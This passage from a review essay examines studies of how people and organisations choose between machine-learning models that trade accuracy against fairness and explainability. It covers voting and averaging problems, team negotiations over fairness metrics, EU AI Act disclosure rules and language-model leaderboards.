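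Several differences could explain why the gap was about 60 percentage points or more for the jurors but much smaller for the online participants. The jurors had days to think and considered all four uses in turn, which may have encouraged them to treat the uses differently. The witnesses may also have influenced them. In the medical cases, the jurors heard from a kidney patient and a stroke charity's support worker, who could speak for the people affected. In the other cases, they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruiters, but not from rejected applicants.

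Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, give some evidence that the stakes affect people's preferences more when they can compare high-stakes and low-stakes cases. In seven studies, they asked 2,475 people about AI systems for tasks such as allocating vaccines and assigning standby seats on flights. In one study, 112 people moved a slider between a completely accurate system that nobody could explain and a completely explainable one that was not at all accurate. They leaned towards accuracy, and more so when the stakes were high. The effect of the stakes was 0.12 standard deviations in this group, where each person saw both high-stakes and low-stakes versions, and 0.06 among 1,344 other people who each saw only one version.

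People in these studies also rated explanations as more important when the stakes were high, yet high stakes made them more willing to sacrifice explanations for accuracy. Both results can hold because higher stakes can make both qualities matter more but increase the importance of accuracy by a larger amount. Researchers can learn which quality people will give up only by making them choose. The kidney vote has the same pattern. Thirteen of the 36 jurors said it was very or fairly important for patients to get an explanation, and 33 voted for the system that gave none, so at least ten jurors did both. Srivastava and colleagues' participants likewise gave accuracy more weight against equality when the stakes were high.

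The slider probably exaggerates the preference for accuracy, because one end represents a system that is not at all accurate, which is useless however well it can be explained. People who avoid that end could still prefer 85% accuracy with a partial explanation to 95% accuracy with none. When the least accurate option was right 75% of the time, Hunsicker and colleagues' participants divided about equally among the three systems.

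Wording may also have contributed, because Nussberger and colleagues defined a more accurate AI as one that makes fewer mistakes. They acknowledge that this definition may have inflated the value people placed on accuracy. The 2025 experiment is the closest test of this. Its estimate suggests some inflation but is too imprecise to show how much the definition mattered.

### How accurate is accurate enough

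How much a missed case or a false alarm matters also depends on the application. *How good is 85%?* (Kay, Patel and Kientz, 2015) presents a survey to measure this before anyone builds the system. The survey describes an application and gives the system's results as counts. For example, an electricity monitor reports the clothes dryer 8 of the 10 times someone used it, mistakes it for a different appliance the other 2 times, and reports it twice when it was off. Respondents rate how acceptable the accuracy is on a seven-point scale, for 16 combinations of precision and sensitivity.

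Kay and colleagues summarise the answers with a weight α between 0 and 1. When α is 0, people care only about sensitivity, and when it is 1, they care only about precision. A system's score is the weighted geometric mean of the two:

score = precision^α × sensitivity^(1 − α)

In the patient example, Model A has a precision of 33% and a sensitivity of 90%, while Model B has 57% and 60%. Model B scores higher when α, the weight on precision, is 0.5 (0.59 against 0.55), but Model A scores higher when α is 0.35 (0.64 against 0.59). The preferred model changes at an α of about 0.43, so a modest difference in how people weigh the two metrics can reverse the choice.

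In the first survey, 50 people rated the electricity monitor, a tool for locating colleagues at work, and two versions of a burglar alarm, one that texted the owner and one that called the police. The two alarms could have the same precision and sensitivity, but a false alarm is more of a burden when the police come. Kay and colleagues report that the sample was large enough to show credible differences in the model's parameters. The score tracked the acceptability ratings within each application. In a later survey about weather forecasts, the method predicted acceptability to within one point on the seven-point scale.

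Later work supports the general idea that people want different things from a system in different uses, but most of it replaces Kay and colleagues' two metrics with one accuracy figure. A hospital that took people's preference for accuracy in medicine to mean overall accuracy would choose Model B over Model A, although participants in those experiments had no chance to say whether they would accept B's missed cases.

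Kay and colleagues' survey also avoids choosing between accuracy and error wording, because each scenario states how often the system was right and how often it was wrong. Neither they nor Hunsicker and colleagues tested whether giving both figures removes the framing effect. Adding a group that sees both figures to the mixed-wording experiment would test this, and vendors could adopt the format at almost no cost.

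## How groups and organisations settle on one model

People who see the same well-designed display still pick different models, and a hospital or a bank can usually deploy only one. The organisation can hold a vote, average people's priorities, have them negotiate, or let a manager decide. The same preferences can lead to different models depending on the method.

### A majority vote and an average

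Suppose Model P is 90% accurate with a gap of 20 percentage points between two groups, and Model Q is 88% accurate with a gap of 2 points. Of the hundred people choosing between them, 89 score each model by its accuracy alone, and the other 11 subtract two points from that score for every point of gap.

| | Value of Model P | Value of Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 89 | 90 | 88 |
| Each of the 11 | 90 − 40 = 50 | 88 − 4 = 84 |
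| Average of all 100 | 85.6 | 87.56 |

Suppose 89 members of a group of 100 value model P two points more than model Q, and the other 11 value Q 34 points more than P. P wins a vote, but Q has the higher average value. An 89-to-11 split is plausible, since two clusters with no clear leaning on fairness made up 89% of the participants in Yokota and Nakao's 2025 survey.

The average reflects how strongly people feel, but it also depends on the scale the analyst uses for each person. Multiplying all of a person's values by the same number does not change which model that person would pick, but it can change which model has the higher average. In the example, the majority's weights on accuracy and the gap are 1 and 0, and the minority's are 1 and 2. An analyst who wants each person's weights to add up to 1 would divide the minority's values by three. The averages are then 81.93 for P and 81.40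 for Q, so P wins. P also wins if the analyst divides by any other number above about 2.1. If the analyst instead gives each person's favourite model a value of 1 and the other 0, each model's average is its share of the vote.

People's choices cannot show which scale is right for comparing how much a metric matters to different people. The original calculation assumes that a point of accuracy is worth the same to everyone, which may be reasonable but is a moral judgement, not a measurement. Averaging the weights from a discrete choice model would also give more influence to people who answer more consistently, because their weights are larger. Kinney's argument for adding up metrics, adapted from Harsanyi's theorem about combining people's preferences, does not settle how much each weight should count either.

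### The person in the middle

A majority vote avoids the problem of scale, and with two metrics it gives a stable result under a fairly mild condition. Suppose each person has a fixed exchange rate, the number of points of accuracy they would give up to narrow the gap by one point. Moving from P to Q lowers accuracy by 2 points and narrows the gap by 18. Anyone whose rate is above 2/18, or about 0.11, prefers Q, and anyone below that prefers P.

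Every other pair of models on the trade-off curve also has such a cut-off. If an odd number of people are ordered by their exchange rates, the middle person is always on the majority's side of the cut-off. That person's favourite model therefore beats every other model in a majority vote. The economist Duncan Black published a closely related result in 1948.

An exaggerated answer also affects the median less than the mean. Luo and colleagues asked their 18 participants how large a difference between groups a fair credit-rating model could have. The answers ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points, with a mean of 9.3 and a median of 9. If the person who said 30 had said 100, the mean would have risen to 13.2 and the median would have stayed at 9. In Yu and colleagues' study, neither end of the curve between errors and disparity had half of the picks, so the median pick was a compromise between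 the two.

A stable result can still be unjust. In the example with P and Q, the person in the middle ignores the gap, so P wins no matter how strongly the 11 people object. If those 11 belong to the group that P serves badly, a vote lets the people who benefit from the gap decide whether to keep it.

### Votes that go round in a circle

With three metrics, people no longer line up along a single exchange rate, and there may be no model that beats all the others. Suppose an agency is considering three models:

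| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model R | 92% | 70% | 6 points |
| Model S | 90% | 90% | 12 points |
| Model T | 88% | 80% | 2 points |

A third of the voters care only about accuracy, a third only about sensitivity and a third only about the gap. R beats S because it is more accurate and has a smaller gap. S beats T because it is more accurate and more sensitive. But T beats R because it is more sensitive and has a smaller gap. The winner of each vote gets two thirds of the votes. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

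Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the winner by having that model enter last. If the first vote is between R and S, R wins and then loses to T. If the first vote is between S and T, S wins and then loses to R.

Leaving a metric out of the display can also change the result, as with Model C in the patient example. Without sensitivity, S becomes a dominated model and the cycle disappears, but only because the third of the voters who care about sensitivity can no longer see it.

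Cycles can occur with three or more metrics, but they don't have to. In the top-three rankings that Luo and colleagues collected, conditional statistical parity beats every other metric head to head if metrics that a person left out count as worse than those they listed. Conditional statistical parity is a variant of demographic parity that compares groups only among people who are alike in some relevant respect.

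### Negotiating a fairness metric

Luo and colleagues had participants negotiate rather than vote. After the private rankings, they formed three teams of six and placed people with similar preferences in different teams, so that members would have differences to resolve. One person did not attend. In a one-hour session, each team had to choose a metric or combination of metrics that every member approved, without help from the researchers.

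Counterfactual fairness and consistency also featured heavily in the discussions, alongside conditional statistical parity. Counterfactual fairness requires a person's prediction to stay the same if only their age, gender or foreign-worker status changed. Consistency requires similar people to get similar predictions.

| Team | How it reached agreement | What it agreed to use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority votes, then discussion of a three-to-three tie | Conditional statistical parity first, then counterfactual fairness if someone complains |
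| 2 | A compromise after votes failed | Conditional statistical parity first, then counterfactual fairness and consistency |
| 3 | A debate between two camps | Counterfactual fairness first, then conditional statistical parity |

People whose first choice had little support compromised most. In Team 1, one member ranked equal opportunity first but ended up supporting their second choice, conditional statistical parity. Another ranked consistency first but moved to counterfactual fairness, which was not in their top three.

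In Team 2, everyone explained their ranking and nobody changed their mind. The members accepted only unanimous decisions, so a vote on a shared top three failed. The member who proposed the eventual compromise suggested using conditional statistical parity first, despite having criticised it in private because age can affect credit history and employment. Five members wanted to add only counterfactual fairness and one also wanted consistency. The team added both, because a unanimity rule lets a single dissenter block a decision.

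In Team 3, the supporters of conditional statistical parity agreed to rank it second after a member on the other side argued that removing the effect of age and gender had to come first. Luo and colleagues observed that some members dominated the discussion, so the ranking may partly reflect who argued most forcefully.

Discussion clearly changed what people were willing to support, but it is less clear whether it changed what they thought was fair. The researchers did not ask for a second private ranking afterwards, which would have helped to tell whether people had been persuaded or had only conceded. In Team 2, at least, the members seem to have compromised without being persuaded.

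The teams' agreements also differed from the combined private rankings. With three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, conditional statistical parity scored 36, consistency 23 and counterfactual fairness 21. Yet all three teams adopted counterfactual fairness, and only one adopted consistency. A member of Team 1 argued against consistency because someone would have to explain what makes two people similar. Groups may therefore favour metrics that are easy to explain, but the evidence is weak because consistency and counterfactual fairness were only two points apart and there were only three teams.

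Combining metrics let the teams avoid harder decisions because they did not have to choose a model. If one candidate did better on conditional statistical parity and another on counterfactual fairness, Teams 1 and 3 could apply their order of priority, but they would still have to agree on how much accuracy to give up and how large a gap to tolerate. No two members of the same team had set the same limits for all three kinds of fairness they considered (group, subgroup and individual).

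### Teams that had to recommend a model

*Value Cards* (2020) describes a class exercise held at Carnegie Mellon University in September 2020. Students read cards describing eight models that predicted reoffending, and each student picked a model alone. Teams of about four then met online, and each team wrote a proposal saying which model policymakers should use, or why the team could not agree. The analysis covers 56 students in 14 teams.

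Eight of the teams also used cards that gave each member a role:

- Judges wanted high accuracy.
- Defendants wanted few false positives.
- Community members wanted few false negatives.
- Fairness advocates wanted small gaps between Black and White defendants.

Students received the role cards before making their individual picks, so their initial disagreements came partly from their assigned roles, and they may have conceded more easily than real stakeholders would.

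The exercise was mainly a test of teaching. Its statistical analysis focused on quiz scores, the metrics that students considered important and how well they understood other people's perspectives, so it does not estimate how much discussion changes choices. But its design, a private pick followed by a team recommendation, is useful for studying whether discussion changes them, because researchers could count how often the team chose each member's model and which roles gave up their own pick.

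The cards may have affected the discussions. The paper's example card describes a model that is 70.4% accurate but misses 65.2% of the people who reoffend. It lists false negative rates of 77.1% for White defendants and 56.5% for Black defendants, a difference of 20.6 points, but gives the disparity as 9%. The false positive rates differ by 9.4 points, but the stated disparity is 7%. Two teammates could therefore disagree about how fair the model is because they had read different lines of the same card.

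Students also received a summary table that marked strong results with gold stars and weak ones with red crosses. Three of its six columns measured gaps between groups, so a student who counted the stars would have given equality half the weight, whether or not they thought it deserved that much. The table also showed that accuracy across the eight models ranged from 43% to 71%, which means at least one model was less accurate than a coin toss. A team could not have told from the stars alone whether a fairer model was still accurate enough to use.

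In *The Model Card Authoring Toolkit*, a later study outside the classroom, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) held workshops in which members of the English and Dutch Wikipedia communities discussed and set the threshold for a model that predicts the quality of contributions. They report that the toolkit helped participants understand the trade-offs, discuss them and decide together. The setting was more realistic than one with students playing judges and defendants, because the participants knew the community that would use the model. But people who understand a trade-off better may still make the same choice, and some may change theirs because a confident colleague disagrees with them.

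Researchers could measure the effect of discussion by asking people to pick a model privately before a meeting and again a week later. A comparison group would also pick twice but would not meet. The second pick should be private too, so that participants do not feel bound by what they said in front of the team.

### When equally accurate models disagree

Sometimes models tie on every metric that people care about but still treat individuals differently. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, asked 358 Americans how an organisation should decide a case when two equally good models disagree about it. Each participant considered one of eight tasks, such as detecting tumours, selecting people for tax audits or upgrading airline passengers, and made eight choices between pairs of methods. Some methods had a small added drawback,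 such as a longer wait to see a doctor.

| What to do when the models disagree | Share of choices it won when offered |
|---|---|
| Let a human expert decide | 80% |
| Train a more complex model and use its answer | about 60% |
| Give the person the favourable outcome | about 58% |
| Use the original model's answer | about 42% |
| Give the person the unfavourable outcome | about 33% |
| Decide at random | 28% |

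Developers usually pick one good model and use it for every case (the fourth row). Participants preferred three other methods to this, so they would probably be dissatisfied with an agency that chose arbitrarily between tied models. However, they disliked random decisions even more. Some philosophers favour randomising because, if every employer uses the same model, the same applicants may be turned away everywhere. Participants may not have considered this, since each scenario described a single organisation.

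Before seeing any of the methods, participants described in their own words what the organisation should do. Of the 358 participants, 244 mentioned a human decision and only ten mentioned chance, so the preference for a human expert did not come only from the methods they were later shown.

However, the scenarios may have encouraged this answer. In each one, the organisation had checked the AI by comparing its decisions with those of human experts, and they agreed most of the time. This made the experts' judgement the standard of correctness, so asking an expert was the obvious way to settle a disagreement between the models. Participants might have been less keen on human decisions if the organisation had tested both the models and the experts against later outcomes.

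Referring every disputed case to an expert may also be impractical. Meyer and colleagues cite estimates from the COMPAS data on reoffending that equally good models disagreed on 44% of cases for one type of model and 69% for another. They suggest combining models to reduce disagreements and having people decide the remaining cases. Participants were fairly comfortable with a more complex model, but the study did not test this proposal.

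Learning that equally good models can disagree did not significantly change how fair participants thought the AI was overall. Their ratings of its decisions fell by about 0.12 points per question on a seven-point scale, and their ratings of how appropriate it was to use AI rose by about 0.13. People can therefore care about how an organisation handles such disagreements without objecting to its use of AI.

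Meyer and colleagues did not include the option of choosing the model that treats groups most equally when models tie on accuracy. They left it out because there are several incompatible definitions of fairness and often no single fairest model. The results therefore do not show whether people would rather use a tie to improve fairness or ask an expert about each disputed case.

### What experts hear before they decide

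In most organisations, a data scientist presents a model to colleagues who know the subject, and they decide, without a vote, whether to use it. For *Are Metrics Enough?* (2022), Suh, Appleby and colleagues interviewed seven data scientists and six subject experts at a large pharmaceutical company, all of whom had worked with models that predict quantities.

The data scientists relied heavily on performance metrics. The median data scientist mentioned them 11 times in an interview, compared with 3.5 times for the median subject expert. Some experts did not know how a metric was calculated, what counted as a good score or how the score related to their goals. One said that people who don't follow a presentation are often too embarrassed to admit it. A lack of questions therefore does not mean that everyone understands and agrees.

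The two groups also judged success differently. A data scientist might compare a model with its earlier versions and see months of improvement, while the experts would ask whether its errors were still too large for the job. The experts wanted to know where a new model was likely to fail and how it compared with the method they already used. A table that lists only the candidate models does not allow that comparison.

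In a follow-up study about six months later, four of the experts assessed a proposal to replace an existing model with a new one in two scenarios, first predicting cars' fuel economy and then house prices. The first presentation gave three standard error metrics in a table. The second added definitions, descriptions of the data, charts and examples where the new model did worse than the old one.

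The experts rated the examples of poor performance 6.75 out of 7 for helpfulness. A heatmap of errors in different parts of the data scored 7.0, but a bar chart of individual errors scored only 2.75 because it looked much the same for both models.

Suh and colleagues report these ratings but not which model each expert chose. Readers could have learned little from those choices, because the new model performed better in both scenarios and all four experts saw the fuller presentation second. A stronger test would include a pair of models in which the one with the better average error fails on the cases that matter most to the experts. If the fuller presentation helps people choose, more of them should notice the failure and reject that model.

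### A menu for a child welfare agency

The choice becomes more complicated when the people who decide are not the people the model affects. Chor and colleagues work through a hypothetical case in which a child welfare agency can offer extra support to 100 foster placements a month. The model lists the 100 children most likely to have to move within six months.

The agency compares models on accuracy, fairness and how easily caseworkers can understand their predictions. Its most important measure of accuracy is precision among the 100 children on the list, because each wasted place could have gone to another child. For fairness, it compares sensitivity between racial groups, so that children who need support have a similar chance of getting it whatever their race.

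Chor and colleagues think it is too hard to agree on weights for these criteria in advance, so the developers set out possible trade-offs for caseworkers and administrators to discuss in open forums. Caseworkers can also check whether the children on each model's list seem right. If no model stands out, the agency can combine the recommendations of several.

This approach avoids asking people for abstract weights, which Ali and colleagues' participants found hard to give. But it has no rule for how the forum should decide if people still disagree, so the problems of majorities, averages and dominant speakers remain. The developers also have considerable influence because they draw up the menu.

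The forums in the example include caseworkers and administrators but not families, although the framework calls for input from people affected by the decisions. Families' input could change which fairness metric the agency uses. If extra support is a benefit, the worst mistake is to miss a child who needs it. But Chor and colleagues note that some caregivers may experience the support as scrutiny or stigma. Unnecessary referrals then matter more, and the agency should compare false positives between groups.

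The best model can also depend on the size of the programme. The model that is best at finding the 100 children at highest risk may not be the best at finding the 500 at highest risk. An agency that expands its programme should therefore compare the models again, even if nobody's priorities have changed.

The example describes a hypothetical choice. Chor and colleagues also mention a real case from Illinois, where the child welfare department hired an outside firm to identify children at risk of serious injury or death. The department stopped using the firm's proprietary model because it labelled too many children as high-risk and missed some who were severely harmed. Outsiders could not examine how the model worked, so a set of trade-offs to choose from would have been hard to produce.

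### What European law requires sellers to declare

An organisation that buys a model depends on the seller for the model's metrics. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, to declare the systems' accuracy levels and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe performance for specific groups of people where appropriate.

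EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties. For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The Act does not prescribe one metric or a standard wording for every system, so sellers will still have some freedom in what they emphasise. If the seller of Model B in the patient example highlighted its accuracy and the seller of Model A highlighted its sensitivity, a hospital would have to ask each seller for the other figure to compare the models. A common format for each type of use, with error counts from the same test cases, would make the comparison much easier.

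The instructions are also written for the organisations that deploy a system. Job applicants and borrowers do not automatically receive them, so the duty does little to help affected people take part in the choice.

### Choosing language models from published scores

Developers of language models publish scores on many tests, and several websites combine them into a single ranking. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have observed organisations or users choosing a language model from these scores. The effect of a higher score on people's choices is therefore unknown, as is whether they respond differently to an overall ranking than to separate results.

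The example of P and Q suggests that the form of the ranking could affect the choice. An overall index sets the weight of each test for everyone who uses it. A simple average also gives more influence to a test whose scores are spread over a wider range, even if nobody considers that test more important, so rescaling the scores could change which model comes first.

Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023, ranks language models by users' votes. Users enter a request, compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The site has used a version of the logit formula to turn these votes into one score per model. Because each model gets a single score, the ranking cannot show a cycle, and it may hide a minority with very different preferences. The votes also record only which answers people like, so they don't show which model people would choose after reading the scores.

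Organisations can try language models on their own work before choosing, so published scores matter less to them than to study participants who saw only a table. Researchers could study this by showing teams that are about to adopt a model either an overall ranking or separate scores for quality, cost and speed, and recording each team's choice before and after a trial on its own tasks. If the two groups of teams chose differently before the trial but agreed after it, the display's effect would have been only temporary.
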